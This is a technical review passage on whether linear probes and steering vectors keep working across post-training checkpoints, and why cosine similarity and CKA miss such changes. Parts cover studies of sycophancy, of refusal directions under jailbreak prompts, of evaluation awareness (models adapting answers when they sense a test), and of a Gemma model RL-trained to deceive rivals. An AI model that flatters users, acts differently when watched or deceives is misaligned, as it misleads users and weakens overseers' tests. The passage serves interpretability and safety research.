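Laubrock's second main test used public data, with statements such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China". Native probes at the answer position separated true from false statements perfectly in every base model (d′ = 4.54, the highest measurable value). Some base models' answers were much less accurate, but SFT raised their d′ from 0.80 to 3.36 in OLMo 2 and from −0.88 to 4.54 in Apertus. The Qwen3 and OLMo 3 base models already answered perfectly.

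Stitching placed this repair mainly in layers 9–16. With the first eight layers from the base model and the rest from the SFT model, both hybrids answered as well as the SFT model or nearly so. With the first 16 from the base model, the repair was gone. Patching then revealed a difference between the two models:

| Hidden states given to the base model | OLMo 2: share of repair transferred | Apertus: share of repair transferred |
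|---|---|---|
| SFT model's states for the statement | up to 82% (layer 12) | up to 23% (layers 12 and 14) |
| SFT model's states after the statement | 97% (layer 16) | 96% (layer 10) |

In OLMo 2, SFT changed how the model represents the statement itself, and the base model's upper layers could already use the new representation. In Apertus, most of the change first appeared at the tokens where the model prepares its answer. The probes could not detect this difference because they read only the answer position and already scored perfectly before SFT.

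Steering along the native truth direction also changed after SFT. At layer 21, it had no clear effect on either base model's answers, but it moved both SFT models' answers the right way and by more than steering along the control directions did. So a native direction can be read perfectly before it can be used to steer the model properly. If a base model's truth direction failed to steer the SFT model trained from it, one would first have to check whether it had ever steered the base model.

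### Training that moves the probe but not the answers

Laubrock also fine-tuned the OLMo 2 base model directly, which gives better evidence of cause than comparing finished models. Every run used the same 20,000 conversations, and some added about 2,000 authorship judgments of German news texts, labeled either correctly or at random. The table gives results for the separate set of newspaper segments. Its last column is the average loss of a moved probe at the answer position in the upper third of the network.

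| Added judgments | d′ of answers | Loss of moved probe, in d′ |
|---|---|---|
| None | −0.06 | 0.22 |
| Correct labels | 2.18 | 2.09 |
| Random labels | −0.06 | 0.86 |

With random labels, the moved probe lost 0.86 d′, although the answers separated the texts as well as they did without any added judgments. A probe near the output can therefore fail even when the behaviour hasn't changed. At the text tokens, moved probes lost at most 0.02 d′ in all three conditions, except on the textbook summaries after training with correct labels, where the loss was 0.15.

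Training on the correct labels also made answers on the chats worse than chance, at −0.58. To explain this, Laubrock trained a probe on the original base model to detect AI-written news, then applied it to the chats. The probe also ranked them backwards, because the signs of AI writing differ between news and chats. Across individual chats, the fine-tuned models' answers correlated with the probe's scores at 0.68, compared with 0.04 for models trained on random labels. The 0.68 correlation remained at about 0.6 after controlling for classifiers that used only the words or characters. Fine-tuning appears to have taught the model to use information that the base model already represented, even on texts where that information was misleading.

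### Sycophancy: directions refitted, not moved

In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) used three benchmarks to measure sycophancy, the tendency to flatter users and agree with them, at every released stage of three open model families. SFT checkpoints were on average as sycophantic as the final models, and always scored at least 85% as high. The preference stage raised the score in only four of the nine combinations of model and benchmark.

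The study computed a mean-difference direction separately for the base and final checkpoints, which are not the same set of stages its benchmarks cover. It used each direction only in the checkpoint it came from, so it doesn't measure how well the base checkpoint's direction still works for reading or steering after further training.

Yang and colleagues compared old and new readings only indirectly. They ranked training datasets by average projection on the sycophancy direction, once using the base model's direction and hidden states and once using the final model's. The two rankings correlated at 0.91 for OLMo 3, 0.66 for SmolLM3 and 0.18 for Tülu 3. Because both the direction and the hidden states changed, we can't tell from the low correlation for Tülu 3 how the base model's direction would have ranked the datasets in the final model.

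The steering effects are also hard to compare across training. On multiple-choice questions, steering the final SmolLM3 strongly mostly made option A more or less likely, whether or not A was the sycophantic answer. Results were clearer on open-ended questions, where sycophancy scores rose from 23 to 50 out of 100 in SmolLM3, from 22 to 49 in Tülu 3 and from 27 to 35 in OLMo 3. But Yang and colleagues ran this test only on the final models. Adding the base models' directions to the same final models would measure how well those directions still steer, and testing them as frozen probes on paired sycophantic and non-sycophantic answers would measure how well they still detect sycophancy.

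### The completed table

The table below places each result among the four outcomes as far as the measurements allow. All figures are for moved directions.

| Result | Reading | Writing | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Du and colleagues, truthfulness | 95–114% retained | 96–106% retained, by addition | Both survive |
| Du and colleagues, refusal, Llama and Gemma Instruct | not measured | 3–11% retained | Only reading survives, or neither |
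| Du and colleagues, refusal, Llama SFT | not measured | 85% by addition, 0% by ablation | Undecided |
| Du and colleagues, refusal, Qwen Chat | not measured | 37% by addition, 89% by ablation | Undecided |
| Laubrock, authorship, text tokens | average loss of at most 0.15 d′ | not measured | Both survive, or only reading |
| Laubrock, authorship, answer position | average loss of 0.7–1.9 d′ in the upper layers | not measured | Undecided |
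| Yang and colleagues, sycophancy | not measured | not measured | None |

None of the three studies found a direction that could still steer the model but no longer be read. This is weak evidence about how common such cases are, because only the truthfulness experiment tested both uses. The refusal direction in the Llama SFT model is a possible example, since adding it still produces 85% of the native effect. It would qualify if a probe along the same direction performed near chance in that model.

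## What cosine similarity and CKA measure, and what they miss

Few studies take a direction from one checkpoint and test it for both reading and steering in another. Researchers more often compare the two checkpoints' internal representations, which requires no steering experiment. Cosine similarity compares the directions found separately in each checkpoint for the same concept, while centered kernel alignment (CKA) compares all of the checkpoints' hidden states on the same texts. Either measure can be close to 1 when the old direction no longer works, or low when it still does.

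### How the two measures work

The cosine similarity of two directions u and v is

cos(u, v) = (u·v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

where ‖v‖ is the length of v. It is 1 for parallel directions, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposite ones. Hidden states have so many coordinates that unrelated directions are nearly always close to perpendicular. In Llama 3.1 8B, which has 4,096 coordinates, the cosine of two random directions typically differs from 0 by only about 0.016. A cosine of 0.2 is therefore far above chance, even though the two directions have little in common. At the other end of the scale, a cosine slightly below 1 may mean nothing, because each direction is an estimate from a limited number of prompts. Cosine also discards length, so it does not change if training moves the two class means twice as far apart along the same line.

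To compute CKA, one runs the same n texts through both checkpoints and stacks the hidden states from one layer as the rows of two matrices, X and Y. After subtracting the mean of each column, linear CKA is

CKA = ‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖)

where ‖·‖ is now the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of all squared entries. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, explain the formula through pairs of texts. For each checkpoint, the dot products between the centered hidden states of every two texts form a table. CKA is the cosine similarity of the two tables, with each table written out as one long list. It equals 1 when both checkpoints place the texts in the same arrangement relative to one another, whatever coordinates they use.

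Kornblith and colleagues wanted to match layers between networks trained from different random starts, whose coordinates have no common meaning. They therefore chose CKA, whose score doesn't change if you rotate the hidden states or rescale them all by one factor. They rejected measures that are also unchanged by every other invertible linear map. Such measures give the same score to practically any two sets of hidden states once there are at least as many coordinates as texts. They also treat large and small components of the hidden states alike, although separately trained networks tend to share the large ones.

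### Changes after the compared layer

Both measures use only the hidden states at the layer being compared. Here are their values for the three cases in the earlier two-dimensional example, with the same texts and noise in both checkpoints.

| What training changed | Cosine | CKA | Reading retention | Writing retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case 1: only the readout changes | 1 | 1 | 100% | undefined; the old vector's effect falls from 1 to 0 |
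| Case 2: the concept moves and the readout widens | 0 | 0.60 | 0% | 100% |
| Case 3: the concept gains a copy, which the readout now uses | 0.71 | 0.85 | 88% | 0% |

In case 1, both measures equal 1 although the old steering vector has lost all its effect.

Case 2 has the lowest similarity of the three, yet the old vector steers as well as the native one. From the two similarity columns alone, a reader would probably guess that steering survived best in case 1 and worst in case 2. The CKA for case 2 can be checked by hand. After dividing by the number of texts, XᵀX is diagonal with entries 2 and 1, YᵀY is diagonal with entries 1 and 2, and XᵀY has rows (1, 1) and (0, 1). The squared entries of XᵀY add up to 3, and XᵀX and YᵀY both have Frobenius norm √5, so CKA is 3/(√5 · √5) = 3/5.

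Computing CKA at every layer helps, because a change in the later layers usually alters the hidden states they produce. Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2023) point out in *Similarity of Neural Network Models*, a survey of similarity measures, that if two models' outputs differ, their hidden states must differ at some layer, unless the final classification layer accounts for the whole difference. That difference in hidden states may be too small for CKA to show, however. Two models can also produce similar outputs from dissimilar hidden states, so a low CKA is weak evidence that behaviour changed.

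### Concepts that take up little variance

Suppose a hidden state has two independent coordinates with variances of 100 and 1, and the concept depends only on the second. If training sets the second coordinate to zero, no probe of any kind can read the concept at that layer any more. Yet CKA between the old and new hidden states is

100² / (√(100² + 1²) · 100) = 0.99995

CKA weights each coordinate by its squared variance, so a coordinate with a hundredth of another's variance has a ten-thousandth of its weight. Even if the erased coordinate had a tenth of the other's variance, CKA would fall only to 0.995.

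This matters for real models because a concept such as refusal takes up one direction among thousands, and the largest components of a hidden state may have nothing to do with it. If only a few of the compared texts involve the concept, the hidden states vary even less along its direction. Using CKA to check whether a detector for private data survived an update would require at least texts with and without private data, and a probe would still be a more direct test.

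### Rotations

CKA is insensitive to rotation, which is useful for comparing unrelated networks but a drawback for comparing checkpoints of one model. If training rotates every hidden state by 90° and adjusts the later layers to match, the model behaves exactly as before and CKA is 1. But the old probe now reads a coordinate that contains only noise, so its AUROC is 0.5, and the old steering vector has no effect, so retention is 0% for both.

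The cosine between the native directions would be 0 here, which correctly indicates a problem. But cosine often indicates a problem when there isn't one. The rotations in Tsatsos's experiment correspond to cosines between 0.82 and 0.96, yet the old probes still worked about as well as before. In the comparison between model families, sentiment vectors whose cosine with Gemma's own vector was near or below zero still had about 70% of that vector's steering effect.

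### Nearly parallel vectors with different effects

A high cosine between an old and a native direction doesn't guarantee that the old one still steers, either. Let the native direction be (1, 0) and the old direction (0.95, 0.31), both of length 1, so that their cosine is 0.95. Suppose the later layers' gradient is (1, −3), which means that the output responds three times as strongly to the second coordinate and in the opposite direction. The native vector then raises the output by 1 per unit of strength, while the old one raises it by

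0.95 − 3 × 0.31 ≈ 0.95 − 0.94 = 0.01

Writing retention is about 1%. The higher the cosine, the more extreme the gradient must be to cancel the effect. At a cosine of 0.72, the gradient's component along the part of the old vector perpendicular to the native direction must be about as large as its component along the native direction. At 0.95 it must be three times as large, and at 0.998 about 16 times.

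Gradients this uneven are plausible. Azizi and colleagues found that removing a few percent of a steering vector's squared length could make it steer noticeably better, even though its cosine with the original vector stayed above 0.97. In the example, the second coordinate makes up about 10% of the old vector's squared length.

The problem can also be invisible in the model's ordinary behaviour. If the second coordinate is always 0 on ordinary text, the outputs are the same whether the gradient along it is 0 or −3, so neither comparing outputs nor computing CKA at every layer would reveal the change. Only pushing along the second coordinate would reveal it. An old vector could easily have a component there if the earlier checkpoint used that coordinate and the later one doesn't.

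Reading can fail at the same cosine. Suppose the native probe separates two classes by 2 standard deviations, which gives an AUROC of 0.92, and the noise is ten times as large along the second coordinate as along the first. The old probe then picks up enough of that noise to lower its AUROC to 0.66.

### Better mathematics at almost the same CKA

CKA can stay high while reinforcement learning (RL) changes a model's behaviour. In *PRISM*, Runwal, Agrawal and colleagues (2026) midtrained several models on about 27 billion tokens and then trained them with RL. For three of the models, they ran the same 200 texts through the checkpoints before and after each stage, averaged the hidden states over each text's tokens, and computed CKA at every layer. The table gives the lowest CKA at any layer for grade-school mathematics problems, next to the share of correct solutions on 200 harder problems.

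| Model | Stage | Lowest CKA | Correct before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Granite 3.3 8B | Midtraining | about 0.63 | 16.9% → 75.5% |
| | RL | 0.9997 | 75.5% → 79.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Midtraining | about 0.78 | 2.6% → 43.1% |
| | RL | 0.9996 | 43.1% → 64.6% |
| Nemotron-H 8B | Midtraining | about 0.41 | 66.6% → 61.6% |
| | RL | 0.9993 | 61.6% → 83.0% |

In Nemotron-H, midtraining changed the hidden states drastically but changed the success rate by only 5 points, while RL hardly changed the hidden states but raised the success rate by 21 points.

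Runwal and colleagues conclude that RL works within the arrangement that midtraining created. In Granite, RL changed the weights about 580 times less than midtraining did, which supports this conclusion. But the way CKA was measured also makes a high value more likely. Averaging over tokens hides a change at a single token, such as the one where the model chooses its next step. The measurement also used the text of problems rather than the model's own solutions.

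Small changes can also add up over a long solution. If the chance of a fatal mistake at each token drops from 0.08% to 0.04%, the chance of getting through 1,000 tokens without one rises from 45% to 67%. Llama's improvement was about that large, and its solutions after RL had a median length of 1,188 tokens. The experiment shows that CKA can miss a change in behaviour, but it didn't use probes or steering vectors, so it doesn't show what happened to any particular direction.

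RL sometimes lowers CKA more than this. *The Reasoning Trap* (2025) compared a model before and after RL on tool use and found that CKA fell smoothly with depth. It fell slightly more in the outputs of feed-forward blocks than in those of attention blocks.

Models can also have a low CKA with one another and still behave alike. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) describes language models trained to have a low CKA with one another. Their hidden states became dissimilar by that measure, but their outputs stayed very similar, as did the gradients of the training loss, which also had a high CKA. Training had lowered the score without making the models compute anything very different. Comparing gradients is more relevant to steering, since a vector's effect depends on the gradient, but the gradient of the overall loss is not the gradient of the one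 behaviour an experimenter wants to steer.

The layer with the largest internal change need not be the layer that matters most for the task. In *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models*, Li, Sen and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four models, from GPT-2 Small to Llama 2 7B, on sentiment classification, question answering and translation. They measured how much the attention patterns changed in each layer and used gradients to estimate how much each connection between components contributed to the task. The components joined by the 400 most important connections preserved at least 90% of performance.

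These components were concentrated in certain layers, but mostly not in the layers whose attention had changed most. The study measured importance only after fine-tuning, so an important layer may already have been important before it. Still, if an old steering vector fails, a layer-by-layer plot of similarity is a poor guide to which layers are responsible.

### Evaluation awareness in Olmo 3

Evaluation awareness is a model's tendency to distinguish a test from ordinary use. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, tracked a direction for it through four checkpoints of Olmo 3, at 7 and 32 billion parameters: the base, SFT and DPO models and the final reasoning model, Think.

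At each checkpoint, they computed the direction as the mean difference between the last-token hidden states of 16 pairs of prompts. The prompts in each pair differed only in framing, with one suggesting a real user and the other an evaluator. To test reading, they used the direction to separate 100 real user requests from 100 questions in MASK, a benchmark for honesty. To test steering, they added it at one layer at a time while the model answered 1,000 MASK questions. GPT-5.4 then scored each response from 0 (no sign that the model was aware of being tested) to 3 (the model openly adapted its answer to being tested). The steering effect is the change in the average score.

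The table combines the cosines with these scores. The study's text gives numerical peak steering effects only for Think, so the table describes how the other stages compare.

| Model | Checkpoint | Cosine with Think's direction | Average score, unsteered | Largest steering effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 7B | Base | 0.72 | 0.003 | smallest of the four |
| | SFT | at least 0.998 | 0.044 | larger than in Base |
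| | DPO | at least 0.998 | 0.047 | larger than in SFT |
| | Think | 1 | 0.069 | about 0.7 |
| Olmo 3 32B | Base | 0.83 | 0.009 | largest of the four |
| | SFT | at least 0.998 | 0.040 | smaller than in Base |
| | DPO | at least 0.998 | 0.043 | about the same as in SFT |
| | Think | 1 | 0.058 | about 0.2 |

Reading improved markedly at SFT and then stayed roughly stable in both models. Plots from Heidari and colleagues show steering effects growing at every stage only in the 7B model, although their summary makes this claim generally. In the 32B model, the base checkpoint responded most strongly to steering, and the effect shrank after SFT and partly recovered at Think. From DPO to Think, the direction and reading hardly changed in either model, but steering became more effective in both.

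If the direction was practically the same vector in both checkpoints, a difference in its effect most likely comes from the later layers, which may have become more responsive to it. This would be a mild, real example of case 1, except that the response grew instead of vanishing, and the change would not show up in either the cosine or the AUROC.

The DPO model's direction would probably steer Think about as well as Think's own does, so writing retention would be close to 100%. Nobody measured this, because every steering test used the checkpoint's native direction. But the two directions have a cosine of 0.998, so the gradient would have to be about 16 times larger along the difference between them to cancel the old one's effect. Retention compares two vectors in one checkpoint, so a study that reported only retention would miss the growth found here by comparing one vector in two checkpoints.

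Several details make the size of the growth uncertain:

- The cosines come from one layer per model, the one where the probe worked best, while the peak steering effect could be at another layer.
- The experimenters scaled each push to the checkpoint's average hidden-state length, so pushes of the same nominal strength could differ in length between checkpoints. The average also included padding tokens, so it depended partly on how the prompts were batched.
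- The listed settings give strengths of up to 2.4 for the 7B Think model and only up to 1 for the earlier stages, although the main text gives 1 as the maximum throughout. If the figure of 0.7 comes from the wider range, part of the growth is just a stronger push.
- Think wrote out its reasoning before answering and the base model did not, so the two produced different kinds of text for the judge to score.

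The judge is also a source of doubt. When Heidari and colleagues rescored the unsteered responses with a looser instruction and a 0–100 scale, 57–67% of the responses from each post-trained checkpoint scored above zero, compared with 3–6% under the original instruction. In the sample they read, most of the responses that scored above zero only under the looser instruction merely discussed the task or an assigned role, so the original, stricter scale seems better. But they didn't rescore the steered responses or check either scale against human raters.

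With only 16 prompt pairs, the direction may also represent something narrower than awareness of being tested. Prompts that refer to an evaluator will produce a direction that partly encodes the topic of evaluation, and steering along it could make the model mention tests for that reason alone. On individual questions, the probe's score predicted the judge's score barely better than a random direction did, which makes it doubtful that the model's unsteered remarks about being tested depend on this direction at all. Ablating the direction would test this.

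### Refusal directions after three kinds of post-training

In Du and colleagues' study, the base model's refusal direction had a low cosine with the post-trained ones, but the checkpoints came from different developers with different data. Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026) made a more controlled comparison in *Beyond Shallow Alignment*. They trained three base models (Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen3 8B) in three ways: ordinary SFT, SFT on answers that first reason about whether a request is safe, and ORPO, a form of preference optimization. They used the same settings throughout, but ORPO needs pairs of answers, so it used a different selection of examples. They then computed a mean-difference refusal direction for each resulting model from 256 pairs of harmful and harmless prompts.

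All three methods changed the refusal direction from the base model's, and the resulting directions also differed from one another. In every model, the directions after SFT and ORPO were more similar to each other than either was to the direction after SFT with reasoning. In Gemma, the cosine similarity between the SFT and ORPO directions fell from 0.8 to 0.72 across the late layers.

These differences are probably real for Gemma and Llama. When Nguyen and colleagues resampled the prompts, the new estimates had cosines above 0.9 with one another. But for the post-trained Qwen models, resampling alone gave cosines of only 0.7–0.8 in the early and middle layers, so a cosine of 0.75 between two training methods in those layers would not be evidence of a difference.

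The table shows how the three Gemma models behaved. The last column gives the effect of pushing each model towards refusal along its own direction, on 250 of the jailbreak prompts.

| Gemma 2 9B after | Jailbreak prompts that succeed | Harmless prompts refused | Jailbreak success, unsteered → steered |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 44.2% | 36.0% | 43.2% → 35.2% |
| SFT with reasoning | 38.6% | 0.8% | 36.0% → 17.2% |
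| ORPO | 3.4% | 31.6% | 3.2% → 2.8% |

SFT and ORPO gave the most similar directions, but ORPO blocked nearly all jailbreaks, while SFT let almost half through. The two methods led to similar refusal rates on harmless prompts only in Gemma. Llama refused 59.6% of these prompts after SFT and 34.4% after ORPO, and Qwen refused 62.4% after SFT and 32.0% after ORPO. In both models, the ORPO rate was closer to the rate after SFT with reasoning than to the rate after SFT alone, even though the SFT and ORPO directions were the most similar.

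Cosine similarity ignores the size of the gap between harmful and harmless prompts, which might explain the difference in Gemma. After ORPO, this gap became unusually large in the late layers, relative to the length of the hidden states. The steering results don't settle the question, because a model with a success rate of 3.2% leaves almost no room for improvement and each model was steered only with its own direction. Adding the SFT model's vector to the ORPO model, and vice versa, would show whether a cosine of 0.72–0.8 is enough for steering to carry over.

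### A proof that similarity does imply the same function

All these mismatches seem to conflict with a theorem in *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (Almudévar and Ortega, 2026). According to the theorem, two networks with similar representations are also functionally similar on every task whose answer the input determines. The reverse is false, because two networks can be functionally similar on one task and differ in everything else they retain about the input.

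The proof is short once the definitions are in place. Two sets of hidden states, Z₁ and Z₂, are representationally similar if neither contains any information about the input X that the other lacks:

I(X; Z₂ | Z₁) = I(X; Z₁ | Z₂) = 0

Here I(X; Z₂ | Z₁) is the conditional mutual information, which is how much information Z₂ adds about X once Z₁ is known. Functional similarity for a task is the same condition with the correct answer Y in place of X. Because Y is a function of X, if Z₂ adds nothing about X, it adds nothing about Y either. A second version of the theorem counts only the information that a limited class of maps, such as linear maps, can extract.

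The theorem is correct, but a CKA close to 1 does not satisfy its condition. In the example with variances of 100 and 1, the old hidden states contain a concept that the new ones lack, so the condition fails even though CKA is 0.99995. Almudévar and Ortega also define a graded score, the share of variance in each set of hidden states that a map from the other can reconstruct. This score would be 0.99 in the example, so it also barely reflects the loss. They treat CKA only as an empirical stand-in for this score. In a test limited to simple fully connected networks, CKA and the score agree closely (R² = 0.94) when the permitted maps are rotations combined with uniform scaling.

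Their measure of function also differs from what steering measures. They use model stitching with a map trained for the task, called the stitcher, and divide the resulting accuracy by that of the network that supplies the readout. In 12,459 comparisons between layers of image classifiers, this ratio was almost always above 0.95 when the representational score was close to 1. The ratio shows whether a newly trained map can use the information, but a steering vector copied between models is used without such a map. If the hidden states were rotated by 90°, a stitcher would learn to rotate them back, whereas the copied vector and the frozen probe would fail.

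In Case 1, the hidden states in the two checkpoints are identical, so they are functionally similar by definition, even though one readout uses the concept and the other uses noise. The accuracy ratio could even exceed 1, because a trained stitcher could swap the two coordinates and raise the new readout's accuracy from 50% to 84%. Almudévar and Ortega say their definition does not require two existing readouts to give the same predictions, only that ideal readouts could.

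The theorem does support a claim about refitted probes. If CKA is exactly 1, one set of hidden states is a rotated and uniformly rescaled copy of the other on the texts compared, so a linear probe refitted on either can separate those texts equally well. Fixing the stitcher to leave the hidden states unchanged, as Laubrock did when joining checkpoints, would make the test better at detecting moved directions, because a rotation would then count as a failure. But case 1 would still pass, since the test compares the new readout only with itself, and the test would still never run that readout on steered hidden states.

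## What a mismatch between reading and writing shows about persistence

Researchers usually test an old direction on a later checkpoint to find out whether a mechanism has persisted, that is, whether the model still turns the concept into behaviour in the same way. The result can't settle this without further assumptions, which the test doesn't check. A working probe isn't enough to show that the mechanism persists. A working steering vector isn't enough to show that the model uses that direction when it isn't being steered, and a failed one isn't enough to show that the mechanism is gone.

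In *Position*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) describe such gaps using the computer scientist Judea Pearl's causal ladder, which ranks questions by the evidence they need. Questions on the lowest rung are about whether two things occur together, those on the middle rung are about what happens if somebody changes one of them, and those on the highest are about what would have happened in a particular case if something had been different. Probing gives evidence on the lowest rung and steering on the middle one, but "this mechanism caused this refusal" is a claim on the highest. In a pilot review of 186 claims from 50 papers on model internals, Joshi and colleagues found that the wording of about half allowed a stronger reading than the evidence supported.

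### "The moved probe works, so the mechanism persists"

Written out in full, the argument is:

- The old direction still separates texts with the concept from texts without it.
- The later checkpoint uses the information that the probe reads.
- It uses this information in the same way as the earlier checkpoint did.
- Therefore, the mechanism persists.

A high AUROC supports only the claim about separation. In *Reasoning Models Don't Just Think Longer, They Move Differently*, Gjølbye, Hansen and Koyejo (2026) tested whether a model uses what a probe reads. They estimated the difficulty of 500 programming and 500 mathematics problems from how often 32 models solved them. In a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model, a linear probe on the hidden states explained about 22% of the variance in difficulty for programming and 30% for mathematics. Simple features of the prompt, such as its length, explained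 only 4% and 8%.

Gjølbye and colleagues also measured how straight a path the hidden state took as the model reasoned, by dividing the straight-line distance between the first and last hidden states by the length of the path between them. After they corrected for the length of the reasoning, harder programming problems had straighter paths, with a correlation of 0.45–0.48 depending on the layer.

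If the model used the probe's difficulty direction to adjust its reasoning, steering along it should change this relationship or the length of the reasoning, but it changed neither. Across nine strengths from −3 to +3 standard deviations, the correlation ranged from 0.36 to 0.53 when steering along the difficulty direction, 0.26 to 0.43 along a random direction and 0.32 to 0.49 along an orthogonal one. The correlation didn't rise or fall steadily with strength for any of the three.

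This shows that a direction can be readable without giving any detectable control over a related behaviour. Gjølbye and colleagues also conclude that the direction plays no causal role in that behaviour, but their data support this less well. All three conditions leave the model unsteered at strength 0, yet their correlations there were 0.53, 0.37 and 0.32. With that much noise, the experiment could easily miss a moderate effect. They also found the same path shapes after erasing the direction, but they erased it from recorded hidden states, not while the model was reasoning. Removing one of 3,584 dimensions from a recording will hardly change the shape of a path, whether or not the model used that dimension. They also did not test whether steering changed the share of correct solutions.

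*Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* (2026) suggests that one reason ordinary probes can make poor steering vectors is that they rely partly on directions that predict the concept but barely influence the output. When its probes could use only the directions with the largest effect on later layers, the median steering effect rose by 17% to 118%, depending on the model, while median detection accuracy fell only from 93.8% to 90.4%.

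The probe's weights alone don't show which parts of the signal the model uses either. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) splits a truth probe into features with a sparse autoencoder, a network that describes each hidden state as a combination of a few features from a large set. When the features to remove were chosen partly by how active they were, removing them flipped the model's behaviour in 17.6% of cases, nearly three times as often as removing the features most closely aligned with the probe.

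Even if both checkpoints use the information, they may use it differently. In Laubrock's fine-tuning experiment, for example, training changed how the model judged authorship, yet probes moved from one checkpoint to the other performed almost as well at the text tokens.

### "The moved vector works, so the model uses that direction by itself"

This argument also has hidden premises:

- Adding the old direction changes the behaviour as expected.
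- The push produces hidden states similar to those the model reaches on ordinary text.
- On ordinary text, the states vary along this direction with the concept, and the later layers respond to that variation.
- Therefore, the model uses the direction by itself.

Suppose the later layers compute

output = h₁ + 5 · max(0, h₂ − 4)

and h₂ always stays between −3 and 3 on ordinary text. The second term is then always zero, so h₂ has no influence on the model's normal behaviour. But if an experimenter adds 10 to h₂ when it is 0, the output rises by 30. The vector steers strongly through a route that the model never takes by itself. Ablating h₂ on ordinary text would reveal this, because the output would stay the same.

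Interventions often produce unusual states. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, give a simple geometric reason. Suppose natural states fill a disc of radius 1 centred on the origin. If you take the first coordinate from (1, 0) and the second from (0, 1), you get (1, 1), which is 1.41 from the centre and so outside the disc. They also found that three common intervention methods, including one that uses mean-difference vectors, all moved hidden states away from their natural distribution.

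Such a shift is harmless if the later layers don't respond to the unusual part of the state, but misleading if that part activates a hidden pathway that produces the expected behaviour. Grant and colleagues built artificial examples of the misleading case but don't claim that every intervention that produces unusual states is invalid.

Makelov and colleagues showed that an intervention on part of a hidden state can succeed through a dormant pathway. Wu and colleagues disputed how common this is, and its frequency in language models is unclear. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) recounts the dispute and offers a way to test methods for detecting such interventions. The test uses a model with added pathways that have no effect on the benchmark prompts, so the experimenters know which interventions succeed by the wrong route.

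Successful steering reveals little about what a model does without it, as Nadaf's results with function vectors show. These vectors make a model perform a task, such as naming a country's capital. In the base version of Llama 3.1 8B, the capital-city vector produced the right answer in 88% of cases. Without steering, the logit lens found the answer's first token among the ten most likely in at most 5.6% of cases at any layer. The criteria differ, because steering counted as successful if the answer appeared anywhere in the first few generated tokens. Still, the high steering accuracy is not evidence that the unsteered model was already producing the answer along this direction.

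Steering also affected the lens's results differently in different models. In the instruction-tuned Mistral, adding the vector for an object's colour raised the lens's success rate from 1% to 92%. In the base Llama, the rate for a word's first letter stayed below 4% at every layer, even after successful steering. Nadaf suggests that the vectors write answer information into the hidden state in Mistral but redirect later processing in Llama, a difference that the steered output alone would not reveal.

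Whether these vectors push the model into states it doesn't normally reach may depend on their strength. Each vector is the average hidden state on prompts with worked examples of the task minus the average on prompts without them. Adding it at strength 1 moves the second average exactly onto the first, which is an average of states the model reaches without steering. But Nadaf searched strengths up to 5 and reported the best result, and strength 5 goes far beyond that average. These results all come from within single models, so they show that the inference can fail but not how often further training makes it fail.

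### "The moved vector fails, so the mechanism is gone"

A null result supports this conclusion only if the experimenter can exclude the other explanations.

| Other explanation | What would happen | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| The push is too weak | The vector works only at a higher strength | Increase the strength until the side effect reaches a set limit |
| The layer or token is wrong | The vector works elsewhere | Repeat at several layers and positions |
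| The behaviour is at a floor or ceiling | A rate of 0% cannot fall, and one of 100% cannot rise | Use prompts with intermediate rates, and push both ways |
| The signal is redundant | Other directions make up for the change | Ablate, then refit a probe to see what is left |
| The native vector fails too | Nothing the experimenter tried steers this behaviour | Test the native vector, and test the old one in its own checkpoint |

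Redundancy can make even very strong steering fail. If an answer depends on the median of three copies of a signal, and two copies agree, steering the third cannot reverse the answer, even though the model uses all three.

The choice of prompts can also hide a vector's effect, much as a ceiling can. Sadeghi and Becker steered three models towards "unknown" on factual questions that the models had answered wrongly. The share of "I don't know" answers rose by 18–44 percentage points when the model's wrong answers varied between attempts, but by only 2–5 points when it kept giving the same wrong answer. A test with only questions that repeatedly get the same wrong answer could therefore make a good vector look almost useless.

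Gjølbye and colleagues took directions for behaviours such as changing strategy from their reasoning model, mapped them into Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and found no consistent steering effect. They don't report whether the original directions steered the reasoning model, or whether directions taken from the Instruct model itself steered that model. The null result could therefore be due to the mapping, the directions themselves, or a behaviour that is hard to steer at all.

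When steering fails, the model may still be using the information. In *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering*, a probe could detect a model's medical errors, but adding a fixed vector didn't correct them. Erasing the information lowered performance by 3.6 percentage points, and this damage was specific to the erased direction, so the model apparently used something there.

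### A truth direction with perfect reading and no steering effect

*The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) shows how much a null result can depend on the details of the test. The prompt states a secret bit, 0 or 1. The model should report it truthfully to a user who claims to be an ally and report the opposite to a rival, using a letter code that changes on every trial. Jayabahu trained one copy of Gemma 2 9B with RL until it deceived rivals on every trial. Another copy was only told to deceive them, and did so about 80% of the time.

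A probe trained on both kinds of user read the true bit perfectly at the final layer in both models. Jayabahu fitted such probes at several layers and used their directions to steer the answers given to rivals. The table gives the size of each steering vector relative to the median norm of the hidden states.

| Model | Layer | Size of push | Truthful answers to rivals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, RL-trained | 32 of 42 | up to 0.09 | 0%, the same as unsteered |
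| | 32 | up to 1.35 | at most 0.2% |
| Gemma, instructed | 32 | up to 0.09 | 21–23%, compared with about 20% unsteered |
| | 32 | up to 1.37, both ways | when the bit is 1: 37–52%, compared with 42% unsteered |
| | 24 | 0.92 or more, both ways | when the bit is 1: 0% or 100%, depending on the sign |
| | 40 | full range tested | almost no change |
| Qwen2.5 14B, RL-trained | 32 of 48 | 1.09 | when the bit is 1: 0% |
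| | 32 | 2.18 | when the bit is 1: 57% |

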